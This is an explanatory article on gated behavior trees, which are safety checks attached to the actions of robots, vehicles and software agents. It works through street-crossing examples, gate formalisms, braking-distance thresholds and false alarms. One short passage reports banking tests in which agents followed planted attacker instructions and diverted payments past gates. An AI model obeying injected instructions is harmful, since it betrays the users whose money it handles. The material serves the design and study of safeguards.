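# Gated behavior trees: safety checks as preconditions on the actions of robots, vehicles and software agents

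## How a behavior tree chooses what to do

A behavior tree is a control program that decides, many times a second, which action an autonomous system should carry out, such as a warehouse robot, a drone, a driverless truck or a video game character. The leaves of the tree are checks and actions, and the branching nodes above them determine which leaf runs. In a gated behavior tree, every action that could do harm has a safety gate, which consists of a check that must pass before the action may run and a fixed response if the check fails. The term "gated behavior tree" dates from early 2026, but roboticists have built such trees under other names for more than a decade, and all of them use the same small set of parts.

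### Ticks and return statuses

The top node of the tree, the root, sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed rate. The tick travels down the branches, and a node runs only while ticks reach it (Colledanchise and Ögren, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, 2017). Each node that receives a tick immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot achieve it, and Running if it needs more time.

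Robots depend heavily on the Running status because an action such as driving to a doorway takes many seconds, while a tick takes milliseconds. An action that returns Running keeps going without blocking the rest of the tree, and the next tick can either continue it or start something more urgent.

A leaf is either an action or a condition. An action does something, such as driving or closing a gripper, and may return any of the three statuses. A condition tests a fact about the world and immediately returns Success or Failure, never Running. By convention a condition changes nothing, though not every library enforces this. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2024) gives pseudocode for the common nodes because the field has no agreed semantics, and it lists side effects in conditions as an open question.

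Most of the decisions happen in two kinds of inner node. A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first that does not succeed:

```
Sequence:
    for each child, left to right:
        status = tick(child)
        if status is Running or Failure:
            return status
    return Success
```

A fallback, which game programmers usually call a selector, tries its children in order until one does not fail:

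```
Fallback:
    for each child, left to right:
        status = tick(child)
        if status is Running or Success:
            return status
    return Failure
```

A sequence behaves like a logical AND and a fallback like a logical OR, except that either can also return Running. Designers use a sequence for steps that depend on one another and a fallback for alternatives in order of preference.

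A parallel node ticks all its children on every tick. It returns Success once M of them have succeeded, where the designer chooses M, and Failure once too many have failed for M to succeed. A robot might use a parallel node to flash its lights while it drives. Champandard and Dunstan point out in *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit* that the code updates the children one after another within the same frame, so "parallel" doesn't require simultaneous execution.

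A decorator has one child and changes either the child's status or when the child is ticked. An inverter swaps Success and Failure. Another common decorator lets its child run for a set number of seconds and then returns Failure without ticking it again.

### A robot at the curb

Suppose a sidewalk delivery robot has to cross a street 7 m wide. At 1.4 m/s, about walking pace, the crossing takes 5 s. A simple behavior tree for this task has a fallback at the root with three children. The leftmost child is a condition that tests whether the robot has reached the far side. The second is a sequence of a condition, "Road clear?", and the action of crossing. The third is an action that keeps the robot standing still.

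```
Fallback
    On the far side?        (condition)
    Sequence
        Road clear?         (condition)
        Cross the street    (action)
    Wait                    (action)
```

Suppose the root ticks ten times a second, and consider three ticks from one run.

At 0 s a van is approaching. The fallback ticks "On the far side?", which returns Failure, and then ticks the sequence. "Road clear?" also returns Failure, so the sequence returns Failure without ticking the crossing action. The fallback then ticks Wait, which returns Running, and the robot stays at the curb.

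At 3 s the van has gone. "On the far side?" still fails, but "Road clear?" now succeeds, so the tick reaches "Cross the street" for the first time and the wheels start to turn. The action returns Running, which the sequence passes up to the fallback. The fallback stops there without ticking "Wait", so "Wait" no longer runs.

At 5 s, when the robot is 2.8 m from the curb, a car turns into the street, so "Road clear?" returns Failure. The tick no longer reaches "Cross the street", so the tree interrupts that action. The fallback then goes on to "Wait", and the robot stops.

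The robot switches from crossing to waiting because every tick starts again at the root and checks the children in order, even though nobody wrote a specific rule for a car that appears mid-crossing. The outcome is bad because the robot is now standing 2.8 m into the road, in the near lane, with a car coming. Waiting makes sense at the curb but very little sense there. This tree has no other action, so it would need more nodes to stop the robot in a better way.

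### Sequences that re-check and sequences that remember

The car affected the robot only because the sequence checked "Road clear?" again before it ticked the crossing action again. Engineers call a sequence reactive if it starts each tick with the first child, even if that child has already succeeded. A sequence with memory starts with the child that last returned Running, and it goes back to the first child only after the whole sequence returns Success or Failure.

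A sequence with memory skips "Road clear?" at 5 s because that check succeeded two seconds earlier. It ticks "Cross the street" directly, and the robot keeps driving in front of the car. Over a full 5 s crossing at ten ticks a second, the reactive version checks the road about fifty times, while the version with memory checks it once.

Nodes with memory exist because some actions leave no lasting trace of their success. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that follows a path of waypoints. If "reached waypoint 1" means "is close to waypoint 1", the condition stops holding as the agent heads for waypoint 2, and a reactive sequence sends it back to waypoint 1. A sequence with memory skips the finished step. The extra node type is not strictly necessary, because a designer can get the same result from reactive nodes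 plus conditions that record what has already happened.

Colledanchise and Ögren advise using memory only where no unexpected event can undo a finished step. Their example is an industrial arm that picks, moves and places parts on a line where human operators make sure nothing else changes. Unexpected events are far more likely on a street.

The node names are easy to confuse. A plain "Sequence" is reactive in the textbook but has memory in BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library that calls the reactive version `ReactiveSequence`. Ghiorzi and Tacchella list these differences in a table. According to the library's reference page, *sequence_node.h File Reference* (Faconti, 2025), the plain node does not tick earlier children again once a child returns Running. In *t04_reactive_sequence.cpp*, a tutorial program hosted by ROS, the Robot Operating System project, a battery check placed before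 a driving action runs once under `Sequence` and on every tick under `ReactiveSequence`. An engineer who copies the street-crossing tree from the textbook into this library without changing the node names therefore gets a robot that checks the road once and does not check again while crossing.

### From video games to drones and robots

It isn't clear who invented behavior trees. Game programmers spread the ideas through blog posts and conference talks. In their survey, Iovino and colleagues credit Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, and then Damian Isla, with the important early work. The steps in Mateas and Stern's sequences could succeed or fail but had no Running status, so one action could not be interrupted for a more urgent one.

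*Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes several ways for a parent node to choose among its children in the shooter *Halo 2*, whose computer-controlled characters drew on about 50 behaviors. The most common was a prioritized list, in which the parent runs the first child that can run, and any child higher on the list can interrupt it on a later tick. Another scheme ran the children in order and never went back to one it had passed. So almost from the start, behavior trees could either re-check earlier children or remember which ones they had passed.

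In 2012 Petter Ögren, then at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, proposed using behavior trees to control drones. His paper, *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees*, sketches a combat drone whose tree has a fallback at the root. The fallback's branches, from highest priority to lowest, respond to a collision warning, respond to a missile warning, handle air combat, send the drone home if a fuel reserve check requires it, and carry out the ordinary mission. Ögren argues that new branches at lower priority cannot weaken collision avoidance, because the tick always reaches collision avoidance first. That is true of the switching logic but not always of timing. In the semantics that Ghiorzi and Tacchella describe, the whole tree pauses while a running action shuts down, so one slow action anywhere can delay the next check of the collision warning.

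Robotics laboratories began using behavior trees around the same time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used them for robot arms, the truck maker Scania chose them for a driverless truck project, and a team from KTH in Stockholm used them in the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest where robots retrieve products from shelves. The navigation software of ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, also uses them.

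### Why engineers prefer them to state machines

Before behavior trees, most designers of robots and game characters used finite state machines. A state machine lists the modes a system can be in and, for each mode, the events that move it into another. A small one is easy to draw and understand, but the number of transitions grows quickly if any mode may have to switch to any other, because n modes then need up to n(n − 1) transitions. A delivery robot with four modes needs up to 12, and a fifth mode adds up to eight more, each with a trigger that someone has to write and test.

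An engineer can add a new behavior to a tree without changing the other branches. To make the robot recharge when its battery runs low, the engineer inserts a subtree with a battery check and a charging action at the right priority. This works because every subtree has the same interface, receiving a tick and returning one of three statuses. Colledanchise and Ögren compare the tick to a function call, which returns to the place that made it. A state machine's transition is more like a "goto" statement, which jumps elsewhere in a program without returning.

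Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, tested this claim in practice. They gave a mobile robot arm the same low-level skills under both designs and had it fetch and place objects. The robot behaved the same either way, but the designs differed in how much work it took to change the program. Adding or removing a behavior took constant effort in the tree, while in a fault-tolerant state machine the effort grew with the size of the machine. A state machine with a tree-like hierarchy also kept the effort constant, but it needed many more graphical elements. By the paper's formulas, ten actions need roughly 357 elements in that design and roughly 69 in a behavior tree.

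Industry still mostly uses state machines, and some people still defend them. A state machine naturally keeps track of past decisions, whereas a tree has to store them in shared memory outside its nodes. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) also rates state machines as better for reacting to events, such as a low battery. This seems to directly contradict the textbook, which counts reactivity among the main strengths of trees, but much of the disagreement arises because the two sources consider different kinds of sequence. Robohub's example tree checks the battery only at the start of the sequence, and the article acknowledges that a reactive sequence would fix this but make the design more complicated.

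Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, drew on 31 studies of how robots adapt to change and concluded that classical behavior trees fall short when a robot must reinterpret its mission, reason under uncertainty or restructure its own program. In many cases, a tree can adapt only by using branches its designers have already included.

### The cost of constant re-evaluation

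The main drawback of a reactive tree is that it repeats work. Every tick starts at the root and retests the conditions on the way to the running action, though most of the results haven't changed. ROS 2's navigation software has a default loop time of 10 ms, according to ROS's *nav2 behavior tree* documentation, or about 100 ticks a second. If "Road clear?" involves running a vision model on a camera image, 100 evaluations a second may be more than the robot's computer can handle. Colledanchise and Ögren concede that continual checking is too demanding or impossible for some applications.

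Ticking the tree less often is the obvious way to reduce computation. Champandard and Dunstan report that many games update their trees only five times a second. At that rate, the delivery robot would travel 28 cm between checks, against 1.4 cm at 100 ticks a second. Isla found another way to reduce computation in *Halo 2*, where tests on behaviors that weren't running could have taken up much of the computing time. Many of these tests shared the same few facts, such as whether a character was in a vehicle, so the program checked those facts first and skipped every branch they ruled out.

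Event-driven trees save more computation by keeping a list of active behaviors and going back through the tree only when something relevant changes. They stay reactive as long as the system detects every relevant change. By contrast, the survey by Iovino and colleagues warns that a tree that re-evaluates only when the current action finishes cannot respond to an emergency partway through. In the street example, such a tree would not check the traffic for 5 s.

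Frequent re-checking can also make a robot switch back and forth between actions. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that recharges whenever its battery is at 20% or below. It repeatedly charges to just over 20%, goes back to work, drops to 20% almost at once and returns to the charger. Their solution is to keep charging until the battery is full. The delivery robot would have the same problem if a distant car kept moving in and out of its sensor's range. "Road clear?" would alternate between Success and Failure, and the robot would start and stop in the middle of the road.

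## How a safety gate differs from an ordinary condition

The "Road clear?" condition kept the delivery robot at the curb partly because of the nodes around it. It came directly before the crossing action in a reactive sequence, and the fallback's next option was to wait. An engineer who rearranges those branches can lose the protection without changing the condition. With a safety gate, the engineer attaches the safety rules to the action itself, so the action runs only while the rules hold, whichever path the tick took to reach it.

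### The rules that make up a gate

Chian and Zhai (2026), in *DS-GBT*, a paper on vehicles in a simulated city, define the gate on a node N as

```
G_N(s) = φ1(s) ∧ φ2(s) ∧ … ∧ φk(s)
```

Here s is the current state, meaning what the system knows about itself and its surroundings, such as its speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the type of road. Each φ is a rule that is either true or false in that state, for example "the speed is at most the local limit". The symbol ∧ means "and". The whole system has a larger set of rules, of which φ1 to φk apply to node N. Node N may run only if G_N(s) is true.

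Under this formula, one false rule blocks the action, even if every other rule is satisfied by a wide margin. Adding a rule never allows the action in more states than before. A node with no rules has a gate that always passes, because an empty conjunction counts as true. The formula therefore does not flag the omission if an engineer forgets to assign rules to a dangerous action.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety checks for software agents, defines a gate more broadly. The gate's decision also depends on the actions already carried out and the action now proposed, and the gate can replace the proposed action as well as allow or block it. A gate is sound if no series of proposals can lead to an unsafe run, and transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a run that would have been safe without it. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that allows everything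 is transparent and one that blocks everything is sound as long as doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing was safe for the delivery robot at the curb, but not once it was 2.8 m into the road. It is harder to get both properties, so that the gate stops every unsafe action without any false blocks, which are rejections of actions that would have been safe.

### How a fallback can bypass a check

Suppose the robot is on the sidewalk 10 m from a marked crossing. Roadworks sometimes close the crossing, so an engineer adds a second way over the street:

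```
Fallback
    Sequence
        Road clear?              (condition)
        Cross at the crossing    (action)
    Cross mid-block              (action)
```

The engineer expects "Cross at the crossing" to return Failure when the robot meets a barrier, after which the fallback tries the other route. The root again ticks ten times a second, and both inner nodes are reactive.

At 0 s a van is approaching. "Road clear?" returns Failure, so the sequence returns Failure without ticking the crossing action, just as in the earlier tree. The fallback then ticks its next child, which in this tree is "Cross mid-block". That action returns Running, and the robot drives off the curb in front of the van.

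On each of the next 29 ticks, "Road clear?" fails because the van is still there, and the failure sends the tick to "Cross mid-block" again.

At 3 s the van has swerved past and "Road clear?" succeeds. The tick now reaches "Cross at the crossing", so the tree interrupts the mid-block action when the robot is 4.2 m into a 7 m street. The robot turns and heads for the marked crossing it should have used.

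The check returned the correct result on every tick, but Failure can mean either "this route is closed" or "the road is dangerous", and a fallback tries the next child in both cases. So this robot crosses mid-block when roadworks close the crossing, as the engineer wanted, but also whenever traffic is coming.

The rules of behavior trees don't tie a check to an action. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) describes conditions as guards that are "normally placed before tasks nodes", but this placement is only a convention. Colledanchise and Ögren follow a better convention, giving each alternative under a fallback its own preconditions, but the designer still has to remember to do this for every new branch.

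### Repairing the tree

Copying "Road clear?" into a second sequence, ahead of "Cross mid-block", closes this particular hole, provided the tree also gets a harmless last option. The next engineer to add a way across then has to remember to copy the check again. With gates, the rules stay with the actions:

```
Fallback
    Cross at the crossing    gate: road clear ∧ signal green
    Cross mid-block          gate: road clear ∧ view unobstructed
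    Wait                     no gate
```

When the van approaches, both gates are false, the fallback reaches "Wait", and the robot stays at the curb. Once the road is clear and the signal is green, the robot heads for the crossing. If it finds a barrier there, the action returns Failure and the robot crosses mid-block, as long as the gate on that action passes too. (A car that turns up in the middle of a crossing is still a problem.)

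The new tree has a subtler fault. When the signal is red and the road is empty, the gate on the marked crossing is false, but the gate on the mid-block crossing is true because the signal rule doesn't apply there. The robot therefore crosses 10 m away from a red light. Neither gate has allowed an action that its own rules forbid, but the fallback has again responded to a refusal by trying another action. Designers might disagree about whether this is acceptable. The tree has only the statuses Success, Failure and Running, so a refusal is indistinguishable from any other failure.

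Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, propose trees with any number of return values, each with its own kind of inner node. A node for a given value ticks its children in order for as long as they return that value, and passes any other value straight up to its parent. A sequence is the node for Success, and a fallback is the node for Failure. They compare this to exceptions in programming, where different errors go to different handlers. The extra values can stand for different kinds of failure, for partial success, or for "Unknown" when a robot cannot tell whether a door is locked. The scheme also suits safety gates. If a failed gate returns a new value, Blocked, the engineer can write:

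```
If-blocked
    Fallback
        Cross at the crossing    gate: road clear ∧ signal green
        Cross mid-block          gate: road clear ∧ view unobstructed
    Wait
```

At the red light, the first action returns Blocked. The fallback handles only Failure, so it passes Blocked up without trying the mid-block crossing, and the top node ticks "Wait". A barrier at the crossing still produces Failure, so the fallback tries the mid-block route.

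### Whether an action can work and whether it may run

Many of the conditions in a behavior tree have nothing to do with safety. A robot arm checks that a cup is within reach because it cannot pick up a cup that isn't. This is a task precondition, which tests whether an action can work. A safety gate tests whether the action is allowed. When barriers close the crossing, the delivery robot's task precondition fails even if the street is empty and crossing is allowed, and trying anyway would waste time. When a van is coming, the safety gate fails even though the robot can cross and might well reach the other side, because trying would put people in danger.

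The same measurement can be used in both an ordinary condition and a safety gate. Checking that a robot has enough battery to finish a delivery is an ordinary condition, but checking that it has enough to finish crossing a road is a safety gate, because running out would leave it stranded in traffic. Engineers therefore have to sort checks by what would happen if the robot ignored them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Traversal-as-Policy*, who build gated trees from the logs of software agents, keep the two apart in their code. Preconditions filter out steps that aren't feasible, and they never override a gate. The gates cover four kinds of operation: writing or deleting files, starting processes, sending data over a network, and reading sensitive material. Each such operation must pass a global gate, which applies everywhere in the tree, and the local gate of the current node:

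```
Allowed = G_global ∧ G_local
```

A local gate can add restrictions but cannot remove those set by a global gate. The global gate also applies when the agent is doing something the tree has no branch for, whereas an ordinary condition protects only the branch it sits in.

Harmless actions need no gate, and leaving them open can let a robot find out what is wrong and report it. In *BT-Agent* (2026), where a language model directs a robot through ready-made skills, the robot can still search its memory of the scene and survey its cameras while the system blocks its physical actions.

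*BT-Agent* also divides checks by when they apply. Preconditions determine whether a physical skill may start, and the tree rechecks guards on every tick to determine whether it may continue. For example, navigation needs a known target before it starts. If the robot then loses track of its own position, a guard fails, the tree interrupts the branch, and the controller receives a request to stop. A safety gate on a long action has to check both before and during the action, since the van may arrive before the crossing or during it.

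Engineers also treat gates differently when they revise a tree. They routinely loosen or delete an ordinary condition that gets in the way of the task. Li and colleagues let their software revise its own tree, but it may add gates, not delete or weaken them. A new branch inherits its parent's local gates, and before accepting a change the software replays old unsafe episodes to confirm that the gates still block them. If the system mistakenly records a harmless case as unsafe, every later version must keep blocking it. To limit overblocking, Li and colleagues test each updated gate on a sample of harmless cases and cap the share it may block.

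### The objection that a gate is only a condition

A gated action whose refusals count as Failure behaves exactly like a reactive sequence with the rules φ1 to φk at the front and the action at the end. In terms of the range of possible behavior, such a gate is therefore equivalent to ordinary conditions, as Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) prove in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*.

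A controller can be modelled as a function from everything it has sensed so far to an action. A behavior tree without stored variables uses only the latest input, and such trees can provably produce every function from the latest input to an action. Adding a gate that reads only the latest input changes which of these functions the tree computes, but the result is still one of them, so some tree without gates computes it too. This remains true with the Blocked status, because trees that use it also depend only on the latest input.

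Some gates depend on the past. A rule such as "no more than three attempts to cross in ten minutes" needs a stored count, and the gates in *Traversal-as-Policy* read a short history of recent risky operations. Trees that can read and write stored variables are as expressive as state machines and strictly more expressive than trees that can't. The added expressiveness comes from the storage, so an ordinary condition with access to the same count would gain just as much.

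Expressive power is a poor guide to what engineers should use, though. The proof that these controllers are all equivalent relies on a list with one entry for every possible input, which is more than a million entries for a robot that tracks 20 true-or-false facts. Biggar and colleagues compare the equivalence result to a 1966 theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, which showed that any program can be written without "goto" statements if it has loops, if-statements and some extra variables. Donald Knuth objected that the mechanical translation removed the jumps but also lost the program's structure. Structured programming caught on because it made programs easier to read and maintain, and any case for gates has to show that they do the same for controllers.

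Part of the case for gates is that they make actions safer to reuse. Biggar and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that information relevant to an action wherever it appears should be stored with the action. An engineer who copies a gated "Cross the street" into another robot's tree copies its safety rules too. If the check is a separate leaf in the sequence, the engineer can easily forget to copy it.

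Gates also make omissions easier to find. Given a list of risky actions, a program can visit each node once and report any risky action without a gate. In a conventional tree, the program must determine whether any possible run reaches the action without passing the check, as happened with the mid-block crossing. Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues (2023) worked with Magazino, a German maker of warehouse robots. *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees* reports that hidden inconsistencies between nodes are common even in commercially deployed robots. For instance, one node may use a position estimate before another has computed it. Their software searches for a run that violates a given constraint and prints it step by step, and it can handle trees of more than 3,000 nodes.

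Software can check conventional behavior trees too, but someone first has to tell it what each node requires. An engineer who has written down that crossing requires a clear road has already built most of the gate.

A further argument for gates is that they still work when the component choosing the actions chooses badly. *SharedKV-BT* (2026) tested this in a small experiment with a block-stacking robot, in which a model scores the available actions. The experiment replayed identical scores from 15 saved moments in five runs under different rules. With the full tree, there were no errors. Without the restriction on which actions were available at each stage, the system selected "done" too early at 10 of the 15 moments. The saved moments came from grasping, placing and completion, so these 10 may well be all the moments at which "done" was premature. Since the scores never changed, the restriction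 alone made the difference. However, the restriction enforces the order of steps more than safety, and 15 selected moments cannot show how often such errors would occur in new runs.

### Where the idea and the name come from

Roboticists put safety first in their trees long before anyone used the term "gate". Ögren's 2012 combat drone had collision avoidance in its highest-priority branch. In *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, Pereira and Engel (2015) state the general principle that avoiding collisions or falls matters more than exploring, so it belongs further left in the tree. They let some nodes learn by trial and error, but a human expert fixed the tree's overall structure. Colledanchise and Ögren use a sequence for safety, with a battery check before the robot's main task. In all of these designs, safety depends on where the designer puts the branches.

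Giunchiglia, Colledanchise and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Behavior Trees*, attached conditions to the actions themselves. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and postconditions, which hold after it succeeds. They took this arrangement from AI planning. In one example, a robot beside a person in the living room has to fetch a bottle from the kitchen and ask for help if anything goes wrong. It drives to the kitchen but cannot find the bottle. The fallback then ticks "Ask for help", whose precondition is that a person is nearby, but the person is still in the living room. The mid-block crossing went wrong in the same way, when an earlier failure sent the tick to an action whose condition didn't hold.

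Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote software that catches such cases before the robot runs. It translates the tree into a logical formula and uses a standard solver to find any run that reaches an action whose precondition is false. This took under 100 milliseconds for each of their examples. To keep the formula simple, they assume that every action finishes within one time step, so a robot still needs to monitor the conditions while it works. Their conditions are task preconditions rather than safety gates, because violating them does no harm, as when a robot asks for help in an empty kitchen.

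The name "gated behavior tree" seems to come from Li and colleagues, who submitted their paper on January 30, 2026. Chian and Zhai, whose paper appeared on March 25, credit them with the idea but use the name for a rather different design. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model proposes the next step and the software matches it to one of the current node's children. No tick passes through the children from left to right, so this is a behavior tree only in a loose sense. Chian and Zhai's design is closer to robotics, with gates in front of driving actions and recovery subtrees for when a gate fails. But they also let their system modify existing gate conditions as it gains experience, without Li and colleagues' ban on weakening them.

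## What a gate reads, how its threshold is set and how often it is checked

Every rule in a gate must evaluate to true or false, but few of a robot's sensors output true or false directly. A laser scanner, for example, returns distances, and a camera returns pixels. The engineer has to choose what the rule reads, what threshold separates safe from unsafe, and how often to check the rule. A careless choice lets dangers through or causes so many false blocks that someone eventually switches the gate off.

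### Measurements, commands and scores

Most gates on robots and vehicles compare a measured quantity, such as distance, speed or battery charge, with a limit. Engineers can test such a gate thoroughly in advance, for example by placing an object at known distances, recording the errors in the readings, and then driving at a foam wall to see whether the vehicle stops in time. These gates usually fail for physical reasons, such as a dirty lens, worn brakes or a glass door that the laser passes straight through. Distance checks also miss some hazards. In *LEASH*, a paper on robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water.

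Gates for software agents usually read a structured record of the command that the agent proposes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines such a gate as a function of three things:

```
g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
```

The function calls no language model and changes nothing, so the same input always gives the same answer. A programmer can test every clause of the rule before anyone uses the system. The gates of Li and colleagues read similar records.

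Such a gate fails when the record contains a falsehood or omits something important. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, guards against falsehoods by taking facts from the results of earlier tool calls and never from the model's own description of them. Omissions are harder to deal with. For example, a rule that only checks whether the payee appears in the account's history cannot stop a diverted payment to someone already there. In banking tests where an attacker planted instructions to divert money, such payments still went through in 7.9% of gated cases for an agent built on a Llama model and 2.8% for one built on Gemma.

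A gate's reliability also depends on whether it reads the command or an estimate of what the agent is doing. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two ways to make an agent complete a verification step before it writes any data. One design inferred which phase of the job the agent had reached and restricted its actions accordingly, but 4.4% of write calls still came before verification, about the same as the 4.3% for an agent with no restrictions. The other design checked each write call directly, and none of its 467 calls came before verification. It also completed 49% of tasks, against 20% for the phase-based design and 46% for the unrestricted agent.

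A third kind of gate reads the score of a learned classifier. In *LEASH*, a model receives camera images and a proposed action and returns a safety score *s* between 0 and 1. Each gate has its own threshold τ and allows the action if *s* is greater than τ. Zhu and colleagues use images because the text of a command is not enough to judge a robot's action. For example, "open the gripper" is harmless when the gripper holds a phone over a table but harmful when it holds the phone over a bowl of water.

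A classifier cannot be tested on every image it will receive, so testing can only estimate how often it errs. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous cases still has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test set. That calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the robot will encounter in use. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of safety, so the engineer has to choose the threshold τ by counting missed dangers and false blocks at several candidate values, using cases that people have labelled.

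### From braking distance to a threshold

For a measured quantity, the engineer can often calculate the threshold. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and starts to brake 0.2 s after its gate fails. It covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 m during the delay. It then covers *v*²/(2*a*) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, where *v* is its initial speed and *a* its deceleration, so it needs 12 m to stop.

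If the gate checks the distance only every 0.1 s, an obstacle can come within 12 m just after a check and go unnoticed until the next one. The vehicle travels up to 1 m in that time, so the threshold has to be 13 m:

```
threshold = v × delay + v² / 2a + v × time between checks
          = 2 + 10 + 1
          = 13 m
```

The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so it dominates in a fast vehicle and hardly matters in a slow one.

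| Speed | Delay (0.2 s) | Braking (5 m/s²) | Between checks (0.1 s) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 1 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m | 10 m | 1 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m | 40 m | 2 m | 46 m |

A fixed threshold of 13 m would be far too short at 20 m/s, and at 2 m/s it would keep the vehicle from moving through a car park. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the manual page for an emergency-stop program in ROS 2's navigation software, describes protective zones that change with the robot's speed. The program can also slow the robot whenever the estimated time to a collision falls below a limit, by default 2 s. If the example vehicle braked fully at that moment, it could stop in time from speeds up to 17 m/s, or only up to 1.7 m/s if its brakes could manage just 0.5 m/s².

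The 13 m figure also assumes a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle is another vehicle approaching at 10 m/s, it covers 23 m in the 2.3 s the first vehicle takes to stop, and the threshold rises to 36 m. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration, the threshold is 23 m even for a stationary obstacle. An engineer who doesn't know the state of the road has to assume a bad one, so the gate will block some safe driving on dry days.

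The delay includes the time the check takes. In Nav2, this is typically 4 to 5 ms for a laser scan with 360 points, and up to about 20 ms for a cloud of 24,000 points. At 10 m/s, the example vehicle travels 20 cm in 20 ms. When Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge in their gates, each call took about 20 s, in which the vehicle would travel 200 m. A robot arm can wait that long before it moves, but a task needed ten or more calls, so they switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice.

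Colledanchise and Natale (2019), in *Analysis and Exploitation of Synchronized Parallel Executions in Behavior Trees*, use a more general form of the margin between checks. They consider a protective subtree that brings a system into a set of good states before the ordinary task resumes. To count as "safeguarding", the subtree must be able to do this from every state within a distance *d* of that set, where *d* is the farthest the system can move in one step. One step of the task then cannot take the system to a state from which the subtree is unable to bring it back. For the vehicle at 10 m/s with a check every 0.1 s, the corresponding distance is 1 m.

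Battery thresholds need a similar calculation. Colledanchise and Ögren note that a rule to recharge at 20% guarantees safety only if the task keeps the robot close enough to the charger to return on that much charge. A threshold that is safe in a small warehouse may leave the robot stranded in a large one.

### False blocks

A gate with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each check can still be a nuisance, because it runs so many checks. At ten checks a second, a ten-minute drive involves 6,000 checks and about six expected false stops. Raising the rate to 100 checks a second would shorten the stopping threshold by only 0.9 m, and at the same error rate per check it would cause about 60 false stops.

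*Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), on radio systems that detect movement, optimizes how often to check so that the system misses as few events as possible while keeping false alarms per minute and checks per second under fixed limits. An alarm that comes after a deadline counts as a miss. This rule suits vehicles, because a correct alarm is no use once the obstacle is closer than the braking distance.

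#### Waiting for repeated alarms

A gate can reduce false stops by waiting for several readings in a row above its threshold. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) studies this rule for software that predicts when a business process will go wrong. An alarm goes off only if the predicted risk stays above a threshold τ for κ consecutive events. With κ set to 1, the alarm goes off at the first event above the threshold, as it ordinarily would. The software has to tune τ and κ together.

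With κ = 3 and independent errors, the chance that three given checks all fail falsely is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so a vehicle driving nonstop would make a false stop about once every three years. Sensor errors are rarely independent, though. Low sun that causes a camera error on one check will probably still be there 0.1 s later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing to the next check, the 6,000 checks contain about three separate bursts of false alarms, and a quarter of the bursts reach three in a row. The vehicle then makes a false stop about every 13 minutes, so the rule reduces false stops by a factor of four, rather than the factor of a million expected with independent errors.

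Waiting also delays true stops. The second and third alarms take another 0.2 s, which raises the vehicle's threshold by 2 m to 15 m. The delay is longer if the sensor misses the obstacle on one of these checks, because the count starts again. A sensor that detects a real obstacle on only 90% of checks has a 27% chance of missing it on at least one of the first three.

Uber's test vehicles had a similar delay in March 2018, when one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The software therefore held back braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. In Tempe the delay began 1.2 s before impact, and the car, traveling at 43 mph, covered about 19 m during that second. The software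 did not alert the operator until the delay ended.

The one-second delay was only one of several faults. By the time the software detected the emergency, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator was also looking down until about a second before the crash. But with a one-second delay at that speed, the software had to detect the danger roughly 19 m earlier, and it detected it far too late for that.

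A gate can also require several points within a single reading to agree, which adds no delay. By default, Nav2's monitor triggers a zone only when at least four points fall inside it, so one stray laser return doesn't stop the robot. However, the robot may miss thin objects. If a scanner measures 360 points around a full circle, neighboring points are about 3.5 cm apart at a distance of 2 m. A 5 cm pole there returns one or two points, so the robot keeps going.

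#### Many gates and two thresholds

False blocks also add up across gates. If an action has to pass ten gates and each blocks 1% of safe actions, together they can block up to 10%. They block 9.6% if their errors are independent, and only 1% if they all fail on the same actions. The risk grows with the length of the task. With independent errors, a job with 20 such safe actions has an 87% chance of at least one false block.

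When a measurement hovers around the threshold, the gate can switch back and forth even if every reading is accurate. The robot that kept returning to its charger had this problem, and Colledanchise and Ögren solved it by having the robot start charging at 20% and stop at 100%. Using separate thresholds for switching on and off is called hysteresis. The example vehicle could stop when an obstacle comes within 13 m and restart only when the way is clear for 16 m.

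The gap has to be created by raising the restart distance rather than lowering the stopping distance. Stopping at 10 m and restarting at 13 m would reduce switching equally well, but the vehicle would stop too late to avoid collisions. Hysteresis therefore adds false blocks, because a stopped vehicle stays stopped even with 14 m of clear road. The gate also needs to store its last decision, since whether it should allow motion at 14 m depends on whether the vehicle is already moving.

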